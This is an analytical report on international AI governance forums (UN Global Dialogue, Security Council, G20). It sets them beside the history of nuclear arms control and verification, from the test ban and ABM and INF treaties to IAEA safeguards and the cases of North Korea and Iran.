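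Two weeks later, Tanner and colleagues convened a group of experts and officials, who were fairly positive. Several thought the panel had widened the UN's agenda from capacity-building to safety and security, and more than one called the meeting the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what it would lead to.

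Before the session, Camelli and de Mooij had proposed a "roadmap" that went considerably further. One of its six annexes would set out a common framework for testing frontier models, with thresholds for what developers must disclose. This would address several weaknesses of the Seoul pledges, under which each company sets its own thresholds. But governments would have to negotiate the annexes, and the Dialogue is expressly a non-negotiating forum. Another body would have to take on the work, or the General Assembly would have to change the Dialogue's format.

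### The Security Council

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, and it has imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons programmes. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, when Britain had the presidency and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the speakers.

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of two leading AI developers, briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The Council is the one UN body that could in theory order states to restrain these companies. But the briefing created no obligations, and the executives, who came as guests, have no duty to return and explain whether they did what they said.

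The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council is very unlikely to impose anything on American or Chinese developers that their own government opposes. If all five agreed, it might act against a smaller state or an armed group that misused AI, but that would not constrain the companies developing frontier AI.

### What governments want, and what each forum can give them

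The American position has changed a great deal. In March 2024, under Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted by consensus. At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as he later did in Delhi. The American delegate in Geneva spoke about adoption, economic growth and preserving liberty.

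China presents itself as the defender of a larger role for the UN. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, China called for a stronger voice for developing countries and supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. In July 2024, it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. It has also been building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026.

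Much of the developing world co-sponsored the 2024 resolution, and its subject is a good guide to what many poorer governments want first. Camelli and de Mooij, citing the ITU, write that more than 150 countries have none of the computing hubs that AI work depends on. Their governments have little use for a rule about when to stop training a frontier model, though they may still suffer if a developer elsewhere makes a serious mistake. A commentator in NDTV Profit predicts that India will seek a middle path at the G20, with computing power and basic models open to the Global South.

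These aims are compatible with one another and, up to a point, with safety. But consensus favours texts that leave out the hard subjects, and because the G20 negotiates in private, outsiders cannot tell who removed them. Delegates had to speak anonymously to Patrick about a dispute over the draft. At the General Assembly, by contrast, the vote on the scientific panel shows who objected, so a journalist or a member of parliament can ask why.

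The General Assembly can also proceed over an objection, as it did with the panel, but it can't make the objector cooperate. The United States, one of the two countries that voted against the panel's members, has three quarters of the computing power, if the panel's estimate is right. The G20 can get American ministers to sign its texts, but it does so by requiring almost nothing of them.

Smaller groups are an easier option for both the United States and China. A month before China's signing ceremony in Shanghai, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunities at a summit on technology supply chains in Washington. Governments can join such a group and still take part in the UN, but each group takes up officials' time and lets its leading power choose the other members.

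The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. No later sessions are currently scheduled, but the panel's mandate runs for three years, so it could go on publishing reports after the forum meant to discuss them has closed.

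## American and Soviet leaders and nuclear arms control

Leaders' promises about frontier AI have so far had no inspectors and mostly no procedure for complaints. American and Soviet promises about nuclear weapons began the same way, but the two governments added inspectors and a complaints procedure over about 25 years, despite trusting each other very little.

### From the Cuban crisis to the test ban

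In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, settled the crisis largely by letter. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also let Moscow know privately that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. It did so, although the two governments signed no text on this part of the bargain and kept it secret for years.

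Khrushchev had agreed to let the United Nations inspect the withdrawal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, but Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, refused to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union instead shipped the missiles home on the decks of freighters, where crews pulled back the covers so that American aircraft could photograph and count them.

The crisis had also shown how slowly the two leaders communicated. The Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the "hotline", which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding. During the Six-Day War of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft had taken off to help a US Navy ship that Israel had attacked.

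The hotline agreement required each government only to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Neither had to send any messages. Operators could check that the other side was complying by exchanging test messages. The American–Chinese channel for AI incidents has no published terms of this kind.

A ban on nuclear tests was much harder, because a country might gain by cheating. Foreign seismic stations could pick up an underground explosion but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Khrushchev often said that three visits a year would be enough and that any more would amount to spying. Even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many visits they needed.

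The two sides haggled over the number for almost three years. The table draws on a Time chronology, the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, and *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, an April 1963 newspaper report that relied on unnamed sources.

| Date | Western position, visits a year | Soviet position, visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | No change reported | None |
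| December 1962 | More than 3 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | Perhaps 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (30 spread over seven years) | A hint that even 2 or 3 might be withdrawn |

Kennedy and Khrushchev had been discussing a nuclear test ban in private letters since the Cuban missile crisis. The two sides eventually differed by only about two inspection visits a year, but they still could not agree. Khrushchev accepted a proposal to receive senior negotiators in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks in a speech in June 1963 and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

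The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty. This removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and they finished in 12 days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which a country can detect from outside the tester's territory. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive dust across borders, where aircraft can collect it on filters, which is how the United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949. The sound of an underwater explosion travels very far, and in October 1963 the United States launched satellites to watch for tests in space.

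The treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and conducted more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign and continued testing in the atmosphere. But more than 120 states have since joined the treaty, according to the Nuclear Museum, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept to its central rule without inspections.

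### The 1972 agreements and national technical means

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against such missiles, because a country that could shoot down most of an enemy's missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the enemy would build more missiles to get through. The treaty at first allowed each side two small defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

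Each government checked the other by "national technical means", which were satellites, seismic stations and other sensors that it operated from outside the other's territory. Satellites photographed the same silos, shipyards and radars repeatedly, and analysts compared the pictures to see what had changed. Radars and listening stations followed test flights and recorded the radio signals that missiles transmitted to send performance data to their engineers. Analysts could use these signals to estimate a missile's range and how much it carried.

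Satellites could count silos quite reliably but not the warheads inside each missile, so the interim agreement limited launchers, not warheads. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew rapidly while they complied with the freeze. This is a serious danger of basing a rule on what outsiders can see, since governments can put their effort into what stays hidden.

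To make the system work, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, for example by blinding a satellite, and not to deliberately conceal weapons in ways that impeded verification. These promises also allowed both governments to rely on spying without discussing it. The United States first officially acknowledged in 1978 that it photographed other countries from space.

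The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegations met privately to handle complaints. They could raise suspected breaches and ambiguous situations, volunteer information, discuss unintended interference with satellites, and agree on procedures for dismantling equipment. When the Soviet Union complained that the United States was hiding missile silos under large shelters during construction, the Americans made the shelters about half as large. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) notes that the Soviet Union usually had to defend its conduct, mostly over ambiguities in the treaty's text. The two countries settled several of these through agreed statements, including one on what counted as testing a system "in ABM mode".

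The commission had no judge and could not punish anyone, so it could do little when one government denied a serious breach, as the Soviet Union did for six years over a radar in Siberia.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A large radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors across all of its territory. Because such radars take years to build, a government that already had one would have a head start on a nationwide defence. In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, thousands of kilometres from the frontier it faced.

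General Richard Ellis, the American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, told his Soviet counterpart that the radar violated the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet Union replied that the radar would track objects in space, a purpose the treaty allowed. A classified American report, which the newspaper obtained, concluded that the radar could not track space launches.

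Soviet officials knew that their explanation was untrue. In an internal note of December 1986, the arms official Vitaly Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inwards, over Soviet territory. He added that the Americans had received many explanations about space and were disputing them, but he apparently saw no problem with continuing to offer them.

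During the dispute, Soviet negotiators offered several bargains. At one stage they demanded that the United States dismantle its own radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 the Soviets, still denying any violation, offered to take down the Krasnoyarsk radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. According to an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, one Soviet negotiator informally suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space, and said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it.

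The Americans insisted that the radar come down. In an August 1988 statement published by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), they said they had been asking for this for more than five years, in the commission and elsewhere. But during the same years, American negotiators were themselves trying to persuade the Soviet Union to loosen or reinterpret the treaty so that the United States could pursue missile defences, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Demise of the ABM Treaty*.

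In September 1989 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been an open violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that he presented the admission as proof of a policy of acknowledging and correcting mistakes. He also argued that it would give Moscow the legal and moral right to press its complaints about the American radars.

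American officials did not see evidence that the Soviets had begun dismantling the radar station until May 1990. The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) describes the work as a bid to clear the way for a strategic arms treaty. No court had imposed a penalty for the breach, and its main consequence was that the United States could withhold an agreement Gorbachev wanted. Six years was a long time to wait for dismantling to begin, and the pressure might well have failed against a leader who cared less about the next treaty.

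Satellites found the radar and showed its location and orientation, the two facts the rule depended on. The photographs made the Soviet account hard to believe, though they could not prove what the builders intended. If the treaty had instead banned radars with "hostile purposes", the two governments could have argued indefinitely.

The ABM Treaty lasted more than a decade after this breach, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The withdrawal broke no rule, since the treaty allowed either side to leave with six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

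### From Reykjavik to the INF Treaty

Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan first met in Geneva in 1985, where they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. They left without signing anything because Reagan would not accept the limits the Soviets wanted on his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a nationwide missile defence.

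Before the collapse, they had agreed on the outline of deep cuts to intermediate-range missiles, many of which could reach European capitals within minutes. On 4 March 1987 the United States presented a draft treaty based on that outline, with comprehensive checks on compliance. By July the Soviet Union had accepted in principle an exchange of data, inspection of bases, and inspectors watching missiles being destroyed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This was a major change, because the Soviet government had once refused to allow more than three visits a year to investigate earthquakes.

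A late dispute concerned West Germany's Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads. The United States refused to include another country's weapons in a treaty between two states. West Germany resolved the dispute by promising to destroy the missiles itself, outside the treaty and its inspections.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and gave the two countries three years from June 1988 to destroy those they had. Because the treaty banned the whole category, even one such missile found after the deadline would have been a breach, whereas inspectors checking a limit of a hundred per side would have had to count them.

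The process began with a data exchange, in which each government declared how many missiles and launchers it had and where it kept them. Inspectors could then check these declarations. The treaty provided for five types of inspection.

| Type | What it checked |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Whether the declared numbers were right, at the start |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and launchers |
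| Close-out | Whether a site had ended all banned activity |
| Short-notice | Whether banned missiles remained at, or had returned to, a declared site |
| Continuous portal monitoring | What left the gates of one factory in each country |

Factory monitoring was the most unusual of the INF Treaty's inspection measures. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, a missile the treaty banned, at a plant in Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The plant still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked very similar from outside, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. The two would have been easy to confuse in satellite images, so the United States stationed inspectors permanently outside the gates to check vehicles as they left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Each team could have up to 30 members, according to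 the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

Many of the missiles were in other countries, which had to let the inspectors in. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that only the United States and the Soviet Union were legally responsible for carrying out the treaty, but they needed these countries' consent. The United States created a new body, the On-Site Inspection Agency, to send teams abroad and escort Soviet teams at home. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the agency's staff took part in more than 600 inspections and escorts in the first three years.

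The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. American inspectors certified the destruction of the last launchers and vehicles on 28 May 1991, days before the deadline. The reduction was real but smaller than it sounds, because the treaty did not require either side to destroy the missiles' warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, notes that each country could adapt the warheads for weapons the treaty did not cover.

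### How the INF Treaty ended

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired on 31 May 2001, although the treaty's ban had no end date. After that, the two countries still had satellites, and either could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission to discuss a complaint, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

The United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials eventually explained that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for other uses, such as launch from ships. Russia then flew it less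 than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

Russia denied this, saying the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaches, including deploying launchers in Romania that could supposedly fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign military attachés what it said was the missile and its launcher. The display proved very little, because observers cannot determine a missile's range by looking at its container.

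The American accusation was probably right, since NATO's members supported it and the account of the tests is detailed. But the public evidence consisted mostly of intelligence agencies' conclusions, because publishing the underlying data would have shown Russia how the United States had collected it. Most outsiders therefore had to decide which government to believe, whereas anyone with a satellite photograph could see the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

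The commission met but settled nothing. The United States announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended that August. American officials had another reason to leave, since China was free to build such missiles and had many. Withdrawal was a limited punishment for Russia because it also freed Russia to openly deploy the weapon it had allegedly built in secret.

### The 1991 pledges

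American and Soviet leaders also made deep cuts without a treaty. In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread among its republics. These included artillery shells, mines and warheads for small missiles, and some were small enough to steal. Negotiating a treaty might have taken years.

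On 27 September, Bush announced on television what the United States would do and invited the Soviet Union to respond. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar pledges. Both sets of pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

| Weapons | American pledge | Soviet pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons of ground forces | Bring home and destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines |
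| Short-range weapons at sea | Remove all from surface ships and attack submarines, and destroy some | Remove all from surface ships and comparable submarines, and destroy some |
| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert |

Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed and extended the Soviet pledges in January 1992, so they outlasted both the leader and the state that had made them. Few arms control treaties have produced as much as quickly as these pledges and their American counterparts did. Russia had brought the short-range weapons back from the other former Soviet republics by May, and in July Bush announced that the United States had completed its own withdrawals from foreign bases and ships.

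The pledges succeeded partly because both governments already wanted to do what they promised. The United States had little use for nuclear artillery in a newly reunited Germany, and Moscow feared losing control of its weapons. Each could also act first without much risk, since it still had thousands of long-range warheads to deter an attack.

But neither side had promised to exchange data or admit inspectors, and national technical means were of little help. A satellite can photograph a guarded bunker but cannot show whether it holds artillery shells, or whether they will be destroyed or kept for use. Governments in the other republics could see the weapons leave, but nobody outside Russia could confirm how many it then destroyed. Outsiders also lacked a reliable starting figure, and estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 differed by thousands of weapons.

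American officials later said that Russia had not finished destroying its ground forces' warheads. Russian officials replied that the pledges had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. They were right that the pledges were not legally binding, and the Americans could hardly prove their claim about the warheads without agreed numbers. In 2026 the United States was still complaining about Russia's short-range weapons, which no treaty had ever limited.

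### The end of New START

Long-range weapons remained under treaty for much longer. Bush and Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991, with inspections modelled partly on those of the INF Treaty. Its last successor, the 2010 New START treaty, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and check how many warheads it carried, which had been impossible to do by satellite in 1972.

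Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, arguing that he could not admit American inspectors while NATO sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending the required data, and the United States withheld its own in response. Both governments said they would continue to observe the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other's warhead numbers through on-site inspections.

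When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest nuclear arsenals were left without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty allowed only one extension, which had already been used, but Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that President Trump had ignored the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told journalists that an informal six-month extension was hard to imagine.

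The American argument for letting the treaty lapse has some force. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate, and pointed to China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. But China is unlikely to accept a binding limit while it is still catching up. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites estimates that the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, while China may reach about 1,000 by 2030. Russia says that if the talks widen, they should include Britain and France, so both governments' conditions make a new treaty less likely.

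No new limits on nuclear weapons have replaced the old ones, but some arrangements that can prevent misunderstandings survive. The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches and operate nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) reports that the Americans used their centre on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that heightened US defences were not aimed at Russia. On the day the treaty expired, the two countries also agreed to restore high-level contacts between their armed forces, which had lapsed in 2021.

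China has far fewer arrangements of this kind with Russia, and barely any with the United States. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with an agreement among all three to notify one another of launches. More ambitiously, they might agree to keep no more than 700 missiles and bombers ready for use, a ceiling China would be unlikely to reach. Satellites could monitor launchers reasonably well, but not the warheads inside.

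Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke of exploring reductions, which he called "a very hard thing to do". The declaration that followed repeats the 1985 Geneva formula and says the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). It sets no date and names no officials to hold the dialogue. Putin acknowledged at a press conference that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

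Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, issued a stronger statement in 2022, which at least named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five have also had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. Kimball wants them to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

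Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence was no more binding in 1985, but two years later they had a treaty with resident inspectors. They already had negotiators at work in Geneva, however, and both wanted reductions enough to compromise. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of starting a formal nuclear dialogue with the United States, with or without China, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. On 26 November the Russian news agency Bashinform cited Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov as saying that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, though the foreign ministries could arrange next steps themselves.

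## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to limit their own nuclear weapons, but by the late 1960s they agreed that other countries should not acquire any. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which about 190 states have joined. Its inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna founded in 1957.

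### How two rivals wrote one treaty

After China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee to consider whether the United States could stop more countries from getting the bomb. The committee concluded that it could, but only with Soviet help. Andrew Coe explains why the Soviet Union was willing to help in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. If the United States let its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union would let its own allies have it too. Neither would gain much advantage over the other, and both would lose influence over their allies. Each was therefore better off refusing everyone, as long as the other did the same.

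West Germany was the main obstacle to a treaty. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, and the Soviet Union feared that this would give West Germans a share in controlling the weapons. The Americans and Soviets put forward rival drafts in 1965. The United States then gave up the fleet, and negotiators agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They did not mention the American weapons already in Europe, which stayed under American control.

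On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted the same text, the *Draft Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), to a disarmament committee in Geneva. They had left the article on inspections blank because several West European countries already had a joint inspectorate and did not want the IAEA to replace it. Negotiators completed the article in January 1968 by letting those countries deal with the agency as a group. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970.

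Under the treaty, a state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promises never to acquire one and accepts IAEA inspections. In return, it keeps the right to civil nuclear technology, which countries that have it promise to share. Article VI, which Mexico proposed in September 1967, commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018), which draws on declassified American documents, traces the article to the fear among countries without nuclear weapons of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The article sets no deadline or numerical targets and gives the IAEA no role.

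Sharing civil technology was a risk because much of the equipment can also help make a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, exploded a device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek weapons. He argues that such programmes attract monitoring and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions.

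American officials noticed another weakness before the treaty opened for signature. They warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Withdrawal requires only three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify it.

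### From a declaration to a sanction

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. For a state without nuclear weapons, the procedure starts with an inventory and, in the worst case, ends in sanctions.

1. The state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, declares all its nuclear material and supplies the designs of its nuclear facilities.
2. Each facility keeps accounts of what enters, what leaves and what remains, and the state reports the totals.
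3. Inspectors compare the reports with the facility's records. They count and weigh items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. If the numbers do not match or the state refuses access, the agency asks for an explanation. The director general reports unresolved problems to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states.
5. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and tell it to put matters right. It reports non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council.
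6. The Council can order the state to comply and impose sanctions that every UN member must apply. This needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

The accounting in the second and third steps uses a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120, ships 100 and ends with 517. Three kilograms are missing. The agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the gap would be worrying, but it might only reflect imprecise measurement. At a plant that handles a tonne of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error comes to ten kilograms, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

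The first three steps are largely technical, and a state cannot easily dispute evidence such as a broken seal. From the Board onwards, governments decide, and they have their own allies and interests. Kaplow (2015) argues that when governments choose which violators to punish, they look at which other treaties a state has joined, taking this as a sign of its intentions and of whether punishment would work.

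### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and for years the agency reported no diversion of its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that ordinary inspectors visited regularly, but they had checked only the buildings and material that Iraq declared.

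In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. Ordinary safeguards mainly let the agency check that a state has not diverted what it declared, while the protocol also lets it look for what the state did not declare. The state must declare more activities, such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away.

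More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but doing so is voluntary, and governments with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk admitted to the bombs only in March 1993. Inspectors were already checking South Africa's declaration, and they now had to establish that the country had kept no bomb or bomb material. They studied years of operating records from the enrichment plant to work out how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced, and compared that amount with the stock. They also watched South Africa disable the shafts it had drilled for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

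South Africa's government had destroyed many of its weapons documents, but it let inspectors go almost anywhere they asked. It had given up the bombs before any inspector arrived, as the Cold War and the conflict in Angola wound down and white rule came to an end, so the treaty deserves little credit for the decision. The inspectors did make the decision believable to other governments, which had good reason to doubt South Africa's word.

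North Korea joined in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratories analysed samples for the agency and found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste, and the government refused. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

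The Board found North Korea in non-compliance within weeks and reported it to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty after talks with the United States, and a 1994 agreement between the two froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller blames both sides for the agreement's collapse. The United States had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, and North Korea had secretly begun to enrich uranium.

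North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test. North Korea had carried out six tests by 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, so the Council lost its own means of learning who was breaking them.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country except North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that none has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. This is an impressive record, but North Korea began working towards a bomb while it was a member. The inspectors caught it with very little evidence. Governments then failed for ten years to agree on a penalty that would change its mind, and it is not obvious that one existed, since China did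 not want its neighbour to collapse.

### Leaders in the Security Council

Ambassadors usually represent their countries on the Security Council. Heads of state and government met there for the first time on 31 January 1992, with the British prime minister, John Major, in the chair. In a statement, they called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a "threat to international peace and security" and promised to take "appropriate measures" over violations the IAEA reported to them.

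The leaders' declaration that proliferation threatens peace mattered because, under the UN Charter, the Council must identify such a threat, or something worse, before it can impose sanctions. The Council used the same language in a binding 2004 resolution that requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. The leaders' promise of "appropriate measures" was much weaker, because each member could decide what was appropriate. When North Korea tested that promise 14 months after the leaders made it, the Council responded with a request.

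President Barack Obama chaired a second leaders' meeting on nuclear weapons on 24 September 2009. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, which dealt with some of the problems North Korea had exposed. The Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the treaty, and committed to discussing any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment from a country that left, and called on all states to adopt the Additional Protocol.

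Most of this was encouragement, and the resolution created no automatic penalty for withdrawal. A supplier would also find it hard to recover a reactor from an unwilling government. The withdrawal provisions remain untested because North Korea is still the only country to have left the treaty.

### Iran

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran, a member of the treaty, was building undeclared nuclear facilities. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran did not, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favor.

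In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the 90 per cent or so that weapons use, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It would also apply the Additional Protocol. In return, the Council suspended its sanctions.

The agreement's "snapback" clause reversed the usual effect of the veto. If another party complained that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not block the sanctions on their own.

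President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Miller notes that the evidence indicated Iran was complying. Iran then gradually exceeded the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but governments still have to apply them. Both countries maintain with Iran that the snapback has no legal force, according to the Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*.

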